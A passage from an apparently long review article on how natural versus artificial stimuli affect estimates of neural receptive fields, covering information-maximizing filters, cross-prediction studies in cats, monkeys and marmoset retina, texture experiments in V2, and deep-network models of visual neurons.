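A researcher can avoid the bias by using a method that does not assume a linear cell. Sharpee and colleagues proposed choosing the filter that carries the most information about the spikes. For a candidate filter $\mathbf{v}$, they calculate its output $x$ for every stimulus and make one histogram of all the outputs and another of the outputs just before spikes. They then compute

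$$I(\mathbf{v}) = \sum_x P(x\mid\text{spike})\,\log_2 \frac{P(x\mid\text{spike})}{P(x)}$$

If the filter's output is unrelated to the cell's response, the two histograms are the same and $I$ is zero. The program adjusts $\mathbf{v}$ until $I$ is as large as possible. The ratio of the two histograms then gives the shape of $g$, so the method does not have to assume one in advance. The derivation does not require Gaussian stimuli.

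For the model simple cell, this method raised the overlap with the true filter from 0.14 to 0.92. The comparison slightly disadvantages the new method, which had a finite set of noisy spikes, while the corrected average was exact. But the new method used about 50,000 spikes. At roughly one spike per 20 frames, that is about a million frames, which would take more than four hours to show at 60 frames a second. The expected error is roughly proportional to the number of pixels and inversely proportional to the number of spikes, so an experimenter with less data has to use coarser images or accept a less accurate filter.

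Different parts of a photograph are so correlated that a model can also predict responses to photographs moderately well with a filter that has little to do with the cell. In a simulation of a complex cell with two filters, the best single filter captured about 60% of the information in the spikes, but a filter chosen at random had a good chance of doing as well. Two filters fitted together captured about 90% of the information, as much as the true filters did.

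Sharpee, Miller and Stryker (2008), in *On the Importance of Static Nonlinearity in Estimating Spatiotemporal Neural Filters With Natural Stimuli*, tested the same idea on real simple cells in the cat's visual cortex. Filters that allowed for the nonlinearity were similar to filters from the linear method when the stimuli were noise, as the theory predicts, but the two could differ profoundly when the stimuli were natural. The filters that allowed for the nonlinearity predicted the cells' responses better and depended less on the choice of stimulus ensemble. Regularizing the linear estimates improved their predictions but distorted the cells' preferences for coarse and fine patterns. So part of the apparent difference between a neuron's behaviour with noise and with natural scenes came from the analysis, but filters from the two kinds of stimuli still differed significantly in their spatial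 properties after the researchers had taken the nonlinearity into account.

One possible explanation for such a remaining difference is that the neuron itself changes. Sensory neurons adapt to the range and pattern of recent stimuli, and efficient coding suggests that a neuron should respond differently when neighbouring points are strongly correlated. Suppose a cell uses the filter (1, 0) during white noise and (1, −0.5) during films, where subtracting the neighbour removes redundancy. Both estimates are then correct for their own conditions, and the cell has no single true receptive field. *Natural Stimulus Statistics Alter the Receptive Field Structure of V1 Neurons* (David, Vinje and Gallant, 2004) draws this kind of conclusion from recordings in awake macaques.

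However, a neuron's estimated filter can change between ensembles even if the neuron doesn't adapt. In another simulation, Sharpee and colleagues gave a model auditory neuron one fixed filter and played it recordings of English and Russian prose. The spike-triggered averages differed between the two languages, and both differed from the true filter. Maximizing information gave nearly the same, correct filter for both. Even this method can mislead if the cell has more filters than the researcher fits, because in a correlated ensemble the best single filter may include features the cell doesn't use. A more direct test for adaptation is to place the same short clip in both ensembles. Once the clip has played for longer than the neuron's memory, a neuron that doesn't adapt should respond to it the same way in both, apart from noise.

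### Combinations that never occur

All these methods assume that the stimuli vary enough to distinguish the candidate explanations, and the three photographs above don't. The wrong filter, (1.5, 0.5), gives an output of 2 for the dark-to-light step and −1 for the other two photographs, so with a threshold of 1 it predicts the threshold cell's responses perfectly. No method can reject it from these data alone. A fourth photograph, with a dark-to-light step in a low-contrast region, would rule it out, because the real cell would fire while the wrong filter would give 0.5, which is below the threshold, and predict no response.

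The same difficulty arises for units in artificial networks, and it is easier to see with familiar objects. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 natural images and suspects that a unit detects eyes. In this collection, most images that contain an eye also contain a face, and every face has a visible eye. She considers four hypotheses. In the table, 1 means that the unit responds.

| Image contains | Natural images | Balanced design | "Eye" | "Face" | "Eye or face" | "Eye and face" |
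|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 500 | 250 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Eye and face | 490 | 250 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Eye only | 10 | 250 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Face only | 0 | 250 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a set of 1,000 images includes ten that show an eye without a face and none that show a face without an eye. The hypotheses that a unit detects "eye" and that it detects "eye or face" differ only in their predictions for a face without an eye, so this set cannot distinguish them, however the unit responds. The same is true of "face" and "eye and face." The ten images of an eye alone can separate the first pair of hypotheses from the second, but they are only 1% of the set. If the unit really detects eyes, a model that says "face" will still be right 99% of the time.

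The covariance correction cannot replace the missing evidence. It recovered (1, 0) from (1, 0.8) because it assumed that the two features' effects add. If they do, the response to a face alone equals the response to both, minus the response to an eye alone, plus the response to neither. For an eye detector this is 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, which is correct. An "eye or face" unit gives the same three responses, so the correction again predicts 0, but this unit's response to a face alone is 1. The choice of "eye" over "eye or face", and of "face" over "eye and face", comes from the additive assumption, not from any observation.

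Looking only at the images that activate the unit most makes the evidence thinner still. An eye detector responds to 500 of the images, 490 of which contain a face. If it responds to all of them equally, and the researcher looks at nine chosen at random, the probability that every one contains a face is

$$\frac{490}{500}\times\frac{489}{499}\times\dots\times\frac{482}{492}\approx 0.83$$

So about five times in six she sees nine faces, which fit all four hypotheses, and "face" is the obvious label. She would need to look at about 130 images to have a 95% chance of finding one eye without a face. Real dataset exemplars are the top-ranked images rather than a random draw, so the figure could be higher or lower for a real unit. It would be higher if the unit responded slightly more to eyes in a complete face, perhaps because such eyes are usually in focus.

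A balanced design removes the ambiguity. With 250 images of each combination, eyes and faces are uncorrelated, and any two of the four hypotheses disagree on at least 250 images. For instance, "eye" and "eye or face" now disagree on the 250 faces without eyes, which could be photographs of people in dark glasses. The images can all be natural, as long as the researcher selects them so that the two features vary independently.

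She needs to test the missing combination, a face without visible eyes, only if she wants to know what the unit computes or how it will respond when such a face appears. If she only wants to predict the unit's responses to more images from the same source, "eye" and "eye or face" are interchangeable, because the source almost never produces an image on which they differ.

### Variables left out and patterns that are too rare

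Controlled designs fail in the opposite way, because they are informative only about the variables the experimenter chose to vary. Suppose the unit responds to fur. If the balanced set consists of human faces and human eyes, the unit won't respond to any of the 1,000 images, and the experimenter learns only that it does not detect eyes or faces of that kind. If the pictures of eyes without faces happen to be close-ups of cats, the result is worse, because fur is now correlated with one of the combinations. The unit will respond only to the pictures of eyes without faces, which matches none of the four hypotheses and could easily lead her to look for a preference for isolated eyes. Large natural collections have the advantage here, because some of the 1,000 photographs would probably have shown animals, and those that activated the unit would have suggested fur.

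Adding every plausible variable to the design quickly becomes impractical. Ten features, each present or absent, have $2^{10}$ = 1,024 combinations, and 250 images of each would come to 256,000. Physiologists therefore usually vary one or two properties at a time, which gives tuning curves that Schwartz and colleagues call "only a partial glimpse" of the whole response function. A parametric experiment may also give a misleading estimate of how much a known mechanism matters. David and Gallant note that some nonlinear mechanisms probably have more influence during natural vision than others, and that their relative importance may be different with synthetic stimuli. An experimenter can use gratings to measure exactly how contrast changes a cell's sensitivity and still not know how much that effect contributes to the cell's response to a forest.

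White noise avoids both problems in principle, because any image could appear and the noise contains no correlations, but in practice the patterns that drive a selective cell almost never appear. For example, a cell might look at 100 pixels, each randomly black or white, and fire only when at least 75 of them match its preferred pattern. This is quite tolerant, since a random image matches 50 on average. But the probability of 75 or more matches is about 1 in 3.5 million, the same as getting at least 75 heads in 100 coin tosses. At 60 images a second, the cell would fire about once every 16 hours, while Hubel and Wiesel could record from most of their cells for only an hour or two. A cell that tolerated 40 mismatches instead of 25 would fire about once or twice a second, often enough to compute a spike-triggered average.

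White noise therefore suits cells that respond to a rough match and becomes less useful as selectivity increases. Theunissen and colleagues cite bat neurons that respond selectively to echolocation calls and songbird neurons that prefer the bird's own song. When neurons respond poorly to white noise, the estimated filter is too noisy to use. Even when noise does drive a cell, they add, the filter may not predict responses to natural sounds or scenes, which can push the neuron into a different operating range. Sharpee and colleagues expected natural stimuli to be most useful in poorly understood later areas, such as V2, V4 and the inferotemporal cortex, where white noise was already known to work less well.

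## Recordings from neurons shown both natural and artificial stimuli

Physiologists can test these ideas by showing the same cell both natural and artificial stimuli and fitting a model to each set of responses. The two models may differ because the cell adapted or because the estimates are biased. They may also differ even though the cell's response function stayed the same, because the two kinds of stimuli drove the cell over different parts of it. Most of the recordings come from the visual systems of cats and monkeys.

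### Models fitted to one ensemble and tested on another

In 2004 David and colleagues compared natural and artificial stimuli in V1 of awake macaques. The natural stimulus had the spatial and temporal statistics of natural vision, and the artificial stimulus was a changing sequence of gratings. They fitted the same type of nonlinear model to the responses to each stimulus, then used both fitted models to predict responses to a new natural stimulus. The model fitted to responses to the natural stimulus was more than twice as accurate on average and did better in over 75% of the neurons. Testing a model on a different stimulus ensemble from the one used to fit it is called cross-prediction.

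The two fitted models differed mainly in inhibition. With the natural stimulus, a stronger inhibitory phase often followed the initial response, and the patterns that suppressed a cell shifted more than those that excited it. These differences in inhibition accounted for the whole gap in accuracy.

A gap like this can appear even if a neuron never changes. Suppose a cell's response is the square of some stimulus strength $x$, and two researchers each describe it with a straight line. The first uses weak stimuli, with strengths 0 and 1, and gets $r = x$. The second uses strong stimuli, with strengths 2 and 3, and gets $r = 5x - 6$. Each line fits its own data perfectly, but the first predicts responses of 2 and 3 to the strong stimuli, which produce 4 and 9, and the second predicts negative responses to the weak ones. If the researchers compare their lines, they may conclude that the cell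 changes its behaviour when stimuli get stronger. They can learn from cross-prediction that at least one line is wrong and which line to use for which stimuli, but not that the cell squares its input.

The form of the model can matter as much as the stimulus. In *Predicting neuronal responses during natural vision*, David and Gallant (2005) fitted two models to the responses of 72 V1 neurons in two awake macaques. They used only films that imitated the input a receptive field would get while the animal looked around a scene. The first model applied a linear filter to the pixels, followed by a threshold. The second treated each frame as a sum of gratings, kept the strength of each grating but discarded the position of its bands, and then applied a filter and a threshold. Like a complex cell, this model responds the same way wherever the bands fall.

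For the same stimulus, the first model predicted 21% of the explainable variance and the second predicted 40%. This supports Rust and Movshon's point that a poor prediction may reflect an incomplete model.

Talebi and Baker (2012), in *Natural versus Synthetic Stimuli for Estimating Receptive Field Models*, recorded from simple cells in cat area 18, a visual area next to V1, while showing white noise, short bars and natural images. For each kind of stimulus they estimated a filter and then a nonlinear function, and they tested each resulting model on all three kinds and on gratings. White noise often drove the cells poorly and gave noisy filters, while bars and natural images gave clear ones. The models fitted to natural images were the best at predicting responses to kinds of stimuli not used for fitting, and they also predicted the cells' tuning for gratings well.

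This result goes further than the macaque one, because the models fitted to natural stimuli also did well on artificial stimuli. In *Natural vs. synthetic stimuli for estimating receptive fields*, a post on his blog xcorr, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault argued that the fitting procedure had nevertheless favoured natural images. The program started with every weight in the filter at zero and changed the weights in small steps to reduce its prediction error. To avoid fitting noise, it stopped when its predictions of separate data began to get worse. But with a correlated stimulus, this procedure fits some parts of the filter much faster than others.

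Mineault's point follows from a short calculation. If the stimulus has variance $\lambda$ along some direction and the step size is $\alpha$, then after $k$ steps the program has recovered, apart from noise, this share of the filter's weight along that direction:

$$1-(1-\alpha\lambda)^k$$

Two neighbouring points with a correlation of 0.8 have a variance of 1.8 along their sum and 0.2 along their difference. With a step size of 0.5, three steps recover 99.9% of the weight along the sum but only 27% along the difference. Stopping there gives neighbouring points similar weights, so the filter looks smooth. For white noise, every direction has a variance of 1 and three steps recover 87.5% of the weight along each, so stopping early shrinks the whole filter without smoothing it.

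Real receptive fields are usually smooth, so smoothing probably makes the estimate more accurate, and the procedure gave this advantage to natural images but not to white noise. Mineault was also concerned that Talebi and Baker fitted the nonlinear function only after the filter, which can bias the filter when the stimuli aren't Gaussian, though he suspected that this would partly offset the advantage from smoothing. He also thought they should have refitted the nonlinear function for each test ensemble, because a cell's sensitivity changes with contrast. He still found the results "pretty convincing". The study is good evidence that natural images are an efficient stimulus for fitting this type of model to these cells. It is weaker evidence about missing mechanisms, since all the models had the same form.

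Baker's laboratory has since extended the method to complex cells. In 2024 Nguyen, Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues used natural images to estimate the receptive fields of simple and complex cells. Their model predicted the responses of simple cells better, but complex cells also responded less consistently when the same image was repeated. The gap was smaller once the researchers accounted for this.

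Theunissen's group made a similar comparison in hearing. They recorded from the auditory forebrain of zebra finches while playing birdsong or random sequences of short tones, and estimated a filter from each. For many neurons the two filters were strikingly different, and the filters from birdsong predicted the responses better. The group concluded that a linear filter describes these neurons incompletely but is still useful if it is estimated from relevant complex sounds. If each filter is a linear approximation to a nonlinear response function, the two would be expected to differ even if the neurons didn't change between songs and tones.

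### Models built with gratings and tested on films

The best evidence for starting with artificial stimuli comes from the LGN. Medical Xpress' *Modeling how we see natural scenes* (2008) describes the finished version of the model that Mante had tested on a Disney cartoon and a film shot from a cat's head. Mante, Vincent Bonin and Matteo Carandini recorded from anaesthetized cats while showing them drifting gratings. They varied the gratings' size, position, spacing and speed, as well as their average brightness and contrast, which change constantly in natural scenes.

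A fixed filter predicts responses poorly when contrast or brightness changes. Carandini and colleagues describe an LGN neuron shown a grating whose contrast suddenly rose from 31% to 100%. A linear filter predicts a response about 3.2 times as large, but the real response changed only slightly in size and became faster. When the average brightness rose from 32 to 56 candelas per square metre, the response barely changed, although a linear filter predicts an increase by a factor of 1.75.

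Mante's model accounts for this with two gain controls. One depends on the average brightness of an area no larger than the cell's surround, and the other on the local contrast, which the model calculates from many small nonlinear units spread across the receptive field. When brightness or contrast rises, the model becomes less sensitive and adds up light over a shorter period. Because the two controls work independently and act within about a tenth of a second, Mante could measure each one with gratings and then calculate the filter for any combination of brightness and contrast, including those in a film.

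The full model corrected the fixed filter's errors in the size of responses to the films, predicting stronger responses during the dark cartoon and weaker ones during the bright forest film. Its predicted responses still lasted too long. Carandini and colleagues suggest two causes that physiologists already knew about. LGN cells tend to fire a burst of spikes after a pause of 100 milliseconds or more, and the mechanism that generates spikes makes responses briefer than a simple threshold would.

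Both models had the same two free parameters, so the improvement can't come from more flexible fitting. It must come from the gain controls or from something else that has the same effect on these films. Garrett Stanley of the Georgia Institute of Technology called the work "a long-needed bridge between the two stimulus worlds". The approach is harder to apply in V1, where researchers know less about which properties to vary. In 2005 Carandini and colleagues wrote that there were still no simple rules for how stimuli outside the receptive field affect a simple cell.

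Simple cells seem to keep much the same basic preferences when shown natural stimuli. Smyth, Willmore and colleagues (2003), in *The Receptive-Field Organization of Simple Cells in Primary Visual Cortex of Ferrets*, flashed photographs at anaesthetized ferrets for 100 milliseconds each. Receptive fields calculated from the responses closely predicted the orientation and spacing of the gratings that each cell preferred. Nonlinear effects, including influences from outside the receptive field, also changed how strongly the cells responded to the photographs.

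Mapping with small squares showed that one of these cells had a receptive field with a light area next to a dark one. Of 500 photographs, the one that drove the cell most strongly had a border in the expected place, but with light and dark reversed. The cell fired when this photograph disappeared, as expected from its map. In the ferret, as in the macaque, a map made with simple stimuli gave a good idea of what excites a cell but left out much of what reduces its response.

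### Evidence that the cell itself changes

Gross (2005), in *Complex Cells in the Brain's Vision Center Tune in to Natural Scenes*, describes a test of efficient coding by Gidon Felsen, Yang Dan and colleagues. They recorded from 36 complex and 14 simple cells in V1 of anaesthetized cats to find which property of natural images affects the cells' sensitivity.

The experiment relies on the fact that any image is a sum of gratings. Its power spectrum gives the strength of each grating, and its phase spectrum gives the position of each grating's bands. Edges depend on phase. For example, if $x$ is position, $\sin x + \tfrac{1}{3}\sin 3x$ is a pattern of light and dark bands with steep borders. The pattern $\sin x - \tfrac{1}{3}\sin 3x$ contains the same two gratings with the same strengths, but the finer one is shifted by half a cycle. At the border $x = 0$, brightness changes at a rate of 1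 + 1 = 2 in the first pattern and 1 − 1 = 0 in the second.

Felsen and colleagues used natural images to estimate each cell's preferred features. They then made random images in which these features had the same contrast as in the natural ones, and compared how steeply each cell's response rose with contrast. Most complex cells were more sensitive to these features in the natural images, while simple cells showed no difference. They also made images with natural power and random phase, and others with random power and natural phase. The complex cells were most sensitive when the phase was natural.

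If only the preferred features mattered, the cells should have responded the same way to natural and random images. Something else in natural images therefore increased their sensitivity, and the last comparison suggests that it was the alignment of gratings to form edges. A weakness is that the features were estimated from responses to natural images, so any error in the estimates could make a cell look less sensitive to other images, though the same error should also have affected the simple cells. Felsen and colleagues attribute the effect to the influence of the rest of the image on the cell's response, which could occur in a circuit that never adapts.

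*Adaptive Filtering Enhances Information Transmission in Visual Cortex* (Sharpee, Sugihara and colleagues, 2006) provides stronger evidence of adaptation. The researchers recorded from cat V1 while showing natural scenes and noise of the same brightness and contrast. They estimated filters by maximizing information, which avoids the linear method's bias with natural images. The cells became more sensitive to spatial frequencies that were scarce in the current stimulus. In natural scenes these are the high frequencies, which carry fine detail. This change increased the information the responses carried about the stimulus and took from 40 seconds to many minutes.

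A filter that keeps changing for minutes while the kind of stimulus stays the same suggests that something in the cell or its inputs is adjusting. If the cell were fixed and only looked different because of the stimulus statistics, the difference would be there from the first seconds of the recording.

Natural images and noise differ in their power spectra and in more complex statistics, so it can be hard to tell which difference caused a change in a receptive field. Sharpee and Victor (2008), in *Contextual modulation of V1 receptive fields depends on their spatial symmetry*, used two artificial ensembles that had the same averages and the same correlations between pairs of points, but one contained more elongated contours. Parts of the estimated receptive fields that resembled an edge, with light on one side and dark on the other, changed systematically between ensembles, while parts that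 resembled a symmetrical line did not. Correcting for correlations between pairs of pixels therefore can't remove every difference between stimulus ensembles.

Noise may also fail to reveal some of a cell's filters. Almasi, Meffin and colleagues (2020), in *How stimulus statistics affect the receptive fields of cells*, showed anaesthetized cats alternating blocks of white noise and natural scenes with the same overall contrast. They fitted the responses of V1 cells with a model that can have several filters. Natural scenes revealed about twice as many filters as noise did, and this wasn't because the cells fired more. The patterns that the filters respond to reached much higher contrasts in natural scenes.

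Almasi and colleagues conclude that V1 cells adapt to the statistics of the stimulus and so code it more efficiently. The contrasts also allow a simpler explanation. Like the imaginary cell that needed 75 matching pixels out of 100, these cells may have had all of their filters throughout, but the noise rarely contained patterns strong enough to activate some of them. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by inserting a few strong examples of the missing patterns into the noise. A cell that already has the filters should respond to these examples.

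### Textures that keep some natural statistics

Photographs differ from noise in so many ways that it is hard to tell which difference a neuron responds to. Researchers studying V2, the area after V1, have dealt with this by making images that share only some properties with a photograph. *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys*, from 2024, describes the procedure. A program passes a photograph of a texture, such as bark or gravel, through a simulated population of V1 cells and measures how strongly the cells respond and how their responses depend on one another. It then adjusts an image of white noise step by step until the cells' responses to it have the same statistics.

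The result looks like the original texture without copying it, and different starting noise gives a different sample. For a control image, the program matches only the power spectrum. This image has the same mix of orientations and spacings but lacks the dependencies between them, so it looks like blurry noise. The two images differ only in those dependencies, so an experimenter can attribute any difference in a neuron's responses to them.

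In 2013 Jeremy Freeman, J. Anthony Movshon and colleagues showed such images to anaesthetized macaques. V1 neurons on average responded equally to the textures and the noise, but most V2 neurons responded more strongly to the textures. People were better at detecting the natural structure in textures that produced larger V2 responses. These experiments followed Rust and Movshon's advice to use artificial stimuli designed with natural images in mind. It would have been hard to show with photographs alone that V2 responds to these particular statistics.

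The same laboratory then used the textures to study the mechanism, varying the size of the patch in *Contextual modulation of sensitivity to naturalistic image structure in macaque V2* (2018). Most V2 neurons had a modest preference for textures when the patches were small, and the preference grew as the patch extended beyond the classical receptive field. Enlarging a patch of noise suppressed the response more than enlarging a patch of texture did. The preference for large textures also developed late in the response, which suggests that it depends on signals from other V2 neurons or from higher areas. A film could have shown that V2 neurons respond strongly to natural scenes, but to find out how the effect depends on stimulus size and time, the experimenters needed to change the size of the stimulus without changing its statistics.

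These results came from anaesthetized animals. *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys* reports simultaneous recordings from V1 and V2 in two awake macaques, trained to judge whether images ranging between texture and noise looked more like one or the other. Single neurons in both areas were much worse than the monkeys at telling the images apart, but V2 neurons came closer than V1 neurons did. In one monkey but not the other, a neuron's firing also predicted the animal's choice when the same ambiguous image was repeated. The researchers conclude that the signals behind the perception of texture probably continue to develop beyond V2.

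An image with matched statistics still lacks much of what a photograph contains, such as objects and the way their parts fit together. Other researchers used high-density electrodes to record from macaque V1 while showing photographs, matched textures and noise. Within 60 milliseconds, neurons in every layer of V1 responded more strongly to the photographs than to either kind of synthetic image. So V1 neurons respond to something in natural images that these textures leave out. Experiments with textures can show which of the chosen statistics matter, but not whether other features matter too.

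### Recent recordings from the retina and from mice

The most direct recent comparison comes from the retina, where cells are simpler than in the cortex and can be recorded for longer. In *Spatial Adaptation of Primate Retinal Ganglion Cells Between Artificial and Natural Stimuli*, Vystrčilová, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) analysed 172 ganglion cells, the retina's output neurons, from two marmosets. They had placed each isolated retina on an electrode array and shown it white noise, then a film with simulated eye movements.

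The researchers fitted each cell with a linear-nonlinear model whose filter was a bell-shaped center minus a bell-shaped surround, each with its own time course. To test a spatial filter on the other stimulus, they kept it fixed and refitted the time course and the nonlinear function. This avoids one of Mineault's objections to the cat cortex study, because a change in the cell's sensitivity can no longer make a good spatial filter look bad.

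The table gives the correlation between predicted and recorded responses when the researchers fitted and tested the whole model on the same type of stimulus, and how much that correlation fell when the spatial filter was fitted to the other type. OFF cells respond when the center of their receptive field gets darker, and ON cells when it gets lighter. Midget cells have smaller receptive fields than parasol cells. The "large OFF" group is a mixture of cell types.

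| Cell type | Cells | Correlation on noise | Drop with film filter | Correlation on film | Drop with noise filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OFF midget | 51 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.05 |
| OFF parasol | 69 | 0.69 | 0.12 | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| ON parasol | 36 | 0.62 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Large OFF | 16 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.02 |

Filters always predicted responses less well when they had been fitted to the other stimulus. For midget cells tested on noise, the correlation was 0.74 with filters fitted to noise and 0.54 with filters fitted to film (about 55% and 29% of variance explained). On film, it fell only from 0.73 to 0.68 when the filters had been fitted to noise (about 53% to 46%). Filters fitted to noise therefore transferred better than filters fitted to film, except in ON parasol cells, where the drops were equal. Talebi and Baker found the opposite in cat cortex. Vystrčilová and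 colleagues warn against reading too much into the sizes of these drops, because films contain large changes in brightness that are easy to predict and make up much of the variance.

The filters for all four cell types had stronger surrounds with film than with noise, and those for midget cells also had larger centers. The researchers suggest that the cells don't use their surrounds during white noise. They point out that retinal surrounds are well established, so the noise filters should have included surrounds if they were simply more accurate than the film filters.

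But a surround also contributes much less to the response to noise, which makes it harder to measure. Suppose a cell has a weight of 1 on its central pixel and −0.1 on each of the eight pixels around it. In white noise, where every pixel has a variance of 1, the surround adds only 8 × 0.01 = 0.08 to a total variance of 1.08, so the output of a model without a surround would have a correlation of 0.96 with the cell's output. On a uniform patch of brightness 1, the surround cancels most of the center and the cell's output is 0.2, while the model's is 1. Rescaling the model would not fix this, because the cell and the model both give an output of 1 for a single pixel of brightness 1 in the center.

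A researcher could therefore miss a surround that was present. The risk is lower here because the model describes the whole surround with a few numbers rather than a separate weight for each pixel. Simpler models without this constraint gave the same result, but they were fitted to the same recordings. Vystrčilová and colleagues say that a third stimulus shared by both conditions would have been ideal, but they had no such data. The film was 25% dimmer than the noise, but they rule this out as an explanation because dimmer light usually weakens the surround. Since the noise always came first, slow changes in the isolated tissue could also have contributed.

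Efficient coding explains only part of the result. It predicts that a surround should remove redundancy by reducing the strong low frequencies in natural scenes, which flattens the spectrum. The researchers tested this by applying each cell's filter to the film. Even in ON parasol cells, filters from noise flattened the spectrum by only 3% and filters from film by 10%, compared with 88% for filters designed to flatten it. In the other three types the effect was negligible, although their surrounds had become stronger. Eye movements and nonlinear processing may remove redundancy in other ways.

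The larger centers of midget cells do fit the theory, since they discard fine detail, which is weak in natural scenes and easily lost in noise. The cortical cells that Sharpee's group studied shifted their tuning the other way, towards fine detail. Both results are consistent with efficient coding, because a cell should amplify a weak frequency if the signal is still stronger than the noise and discard it otherwise. A shift in either direction is therefore weak evidence for the theory unless the experimenter also measures the noise.

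Vystrčilová and colleagues also cite 2025 work by Dimokratis Karamanlis and others that goes against the idea that the retina always removes redundancy. In marmoset and mouse retina, films with natural shifts of gaze made different ganglion cells fire together, which increased redundancy. This happened because the cells combine their inputs nonlinearly. Like the difference between natural and random phase in the cat, this effect could not come from a cell with a single linear filter, and an experimenter who showed only slowly drifting gratings would probably not see it.

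These comparisons all require cells that respond well to both kinds of stimulus. Vystrčilová and colleagues excluded cells that responded unreliably to either, which makes the comparison fairer but leaves out cells that respond only to natural scenes. Li's recordings from the mouse superior colliculus suggest that such cells could be numerous in some areas. A study there limited to cells with good maps from small flashes would have left out about a third of the neurons, and responses to natural and artificial stimuli may differ most in those neurons.

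## Models trained on natural images and probed with synthetic ones

Rust and Movshon wanted researchers to build models with synthetic stimuli and test them with natural ones. Since the late 2010s, many laboratories have done the reverse. They fit a flexible model to neurons' responses to thousands of photographs, then use synthetic stimuli to check the model's predictions or to work out what it has captured. The researcher doesn't have to guess in advance which patterns matter to the neuron. A good model also allows experiments that would take far too long in an animal, because a computer can quickly calculate the predicted responses to a million more images.

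The flexible model is usually a deep network, and recordings from a single neuron don't provide enough data to fit one. Willeke, Restivo and colleagues (2026), in *Deep learning-driven characterization of single cell tuning in primate visual area V4*, showed macaques between 9,000 and 12,075 photographs per session. Their model's input images were 100 by 100 pixels, so even one linear filter would have had 10,000 weights, about as many as there were photographs. Researchers therefore split the network in two. A large core, shared by all the neurons, turns each image into a set of features. A small readout for each neuron combines those features into a prediction of its response, so there are far fewer weights to fit per neuron.

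Deng, Schwendeman and Guan (2024), in *Predicting Single Neuron Responses of the Primary Visual Cortex*, distinguish two ways of getting the core. In the data-driven approach, researchers train the whole network on recordings from thousands of neurons at once. In the task-driven approach, they take the core from a network already trained for another job, such as naming the objects in photographs, and fit only the readouts. Deng and colleagues took the data-driven approach and won one track of a 2022 competition to predict responses in mouse V1. Their predictions explained about 56% of the explainable variance in the final test, against roughly 44% for the baseline network. Much of the improvement came from averaging the predictions of several networks.

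The standard models of 2005 explained 35–40% in V1, though in other animals and with other stimuli. But the competition tested each entry on photographs of the same kind as the training images, so if two features always occur together in them, a model could score well by using the wrong one.

### Testing the models with flashes, bars and gratings

Physiologists have studied the retina with artificial stimuli for so long that they have a list of well-established effects for a model to reproduce. Maheswaranathan, McIntosh and colleagues, in *Deep learning models reveal diverse computations in the retina under natural scenes*, recorded from salamander ganglion cells during white noise and natural scenes, and fitted networks with three layers to the responses of 37 cells. They then gave the networks the stimuli from classic experiments and compared the output with published recordings. The networks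 trained on natural scenes reproduced six effects:

- Stronger flashes make a cell fire sooner.
- When a bar moves across the retina, the cells' activity keeps up with its leading edge instead of trailing behind it.
- When a moving bar suddenly reverses, the cells fire an extra burst.
- When a regular series of flashes stops, the cells fire at about the time the next flash was due.
- When the light and dark bands of a grating repeatedly swap places, some cells fire at every swap, twice per cycle.
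- When contrast rises, the cells become more sensitive to fast flicker.

A linear-nonlinear model with one filter can't produce some of these responses. For example, a cell might add up the light on two neighbouring strips of the swapping grating. At each swap, one strip gets brighter by 1 and the other gets darker by 1, so the sum doesn't change and the model predicts no response. If the cell instead sets the decrease to zero before adding, every swap gives 1 and the cell fires twice per cycle. The network's layers could represent this kind of step, but the network had to learn it from the training data.

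Maheswaranathan and colleagues wanted to know whether the computations that physiologists had discovered with artificial stimuli matter in natural vision. Their result suggests that they do, since natural scenes were enough to produce them in the model. This gives some support to both approaches, because the artificial stimuli had revealed mechanisms that natural scenes engage, and the natural scenes had contained enough information to recover those mechanisms without a separate experiment for each. However, the comparison mostly concerns the shapes of curves measured in other laboratories' cells, so it doesn't show how much accuracy the networks lost on artificial stimuli. It also covered only known effects. For example, the networks could be tested for a response to a missing flash only because someone had already thought of leaving one out.

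In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) ran a more extreme test, building a model of the fruit fly's visual system without any recordings of neural activity. They started from a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons, made with electron microscopes. Their model has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. The map gives the number of synapses between two cells but not how strong a synapse is or how quickly a cell reacts. By assuming that all cells of a type share these properties, they reduced the unknowns to 734. They then adjusted these until the network, together with a small decoder, could estimate motion in clips from *Sintel*, a computer-animated film.

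They tested the trained model with flashes and moving edges and compared it with the results of 26 earlier studies. Physiologists already knew whether 32 of the cell types respond more strongly to light getting brighter or darker. The median prediction of the ten best trained versions was right for all 32, and the best version was right for 30. The model also correctly predicted that T4 cells respond to moving bright edges and T5 cells to moving dark ones, and that the cells that provide their input have no preferred direction.

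The wiring map accounts for much of this generalization, and training on film mainly added the responses to motion. When the researchers kept the wiring but set the 734 numbers at random, the model still accurately predicted the preference for brighter or darker light, but it predicted direction selectivity poorly.

Anatomy may also help a model transfer in the opposite direction. *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit* describes a simulated circuit of mouse V1 that was trained on drifting gratings and then tested on 118 natural images. The median score for similarity between simulated and recorded response strengths rose from 0.24 before training to 0.65 after it. For how selectively cells responded to particular images, the score rose from 0.32 to 0.58. Training on gratings therefore made the circuit's responses to photographs more realistic, but a model without anatomical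 constraints might not have transferred as well.

### What a collection of photographs leaves out

A case from human vision shows how training on natural images can go wrong. Martinez-Garcia, Bertalmío and Malo (2019), in *In Praise of Artifice Reloaded*, studied a model that predicts how visible a change to an image is. Engineers collect data for such models by distorting photographs, for example with heavy compression, and asking people to rate the damage. The model processes an image in four stages, which deal with brightness, local contrast, sensitivity to coarse and fine detail, and finally orientation and scale, using filters like those of V1 cells. In the last stage each filter's output is normalized:

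$$x_i = \frac{e_i}{b_i + \sum_j H_{ij}\,e_j}$$

Here $e_i$ is the energy in filter $i$, $b_i$ is a constant, and $H_{ij}$ is how strongly filter $j$ suppresses filter $i$. The first version allowed suppression only between filters of the same scale and orientation. Fitted to ratings from one of these databases, it predicted them better than the structural similarity index, a standard measure of image quality.

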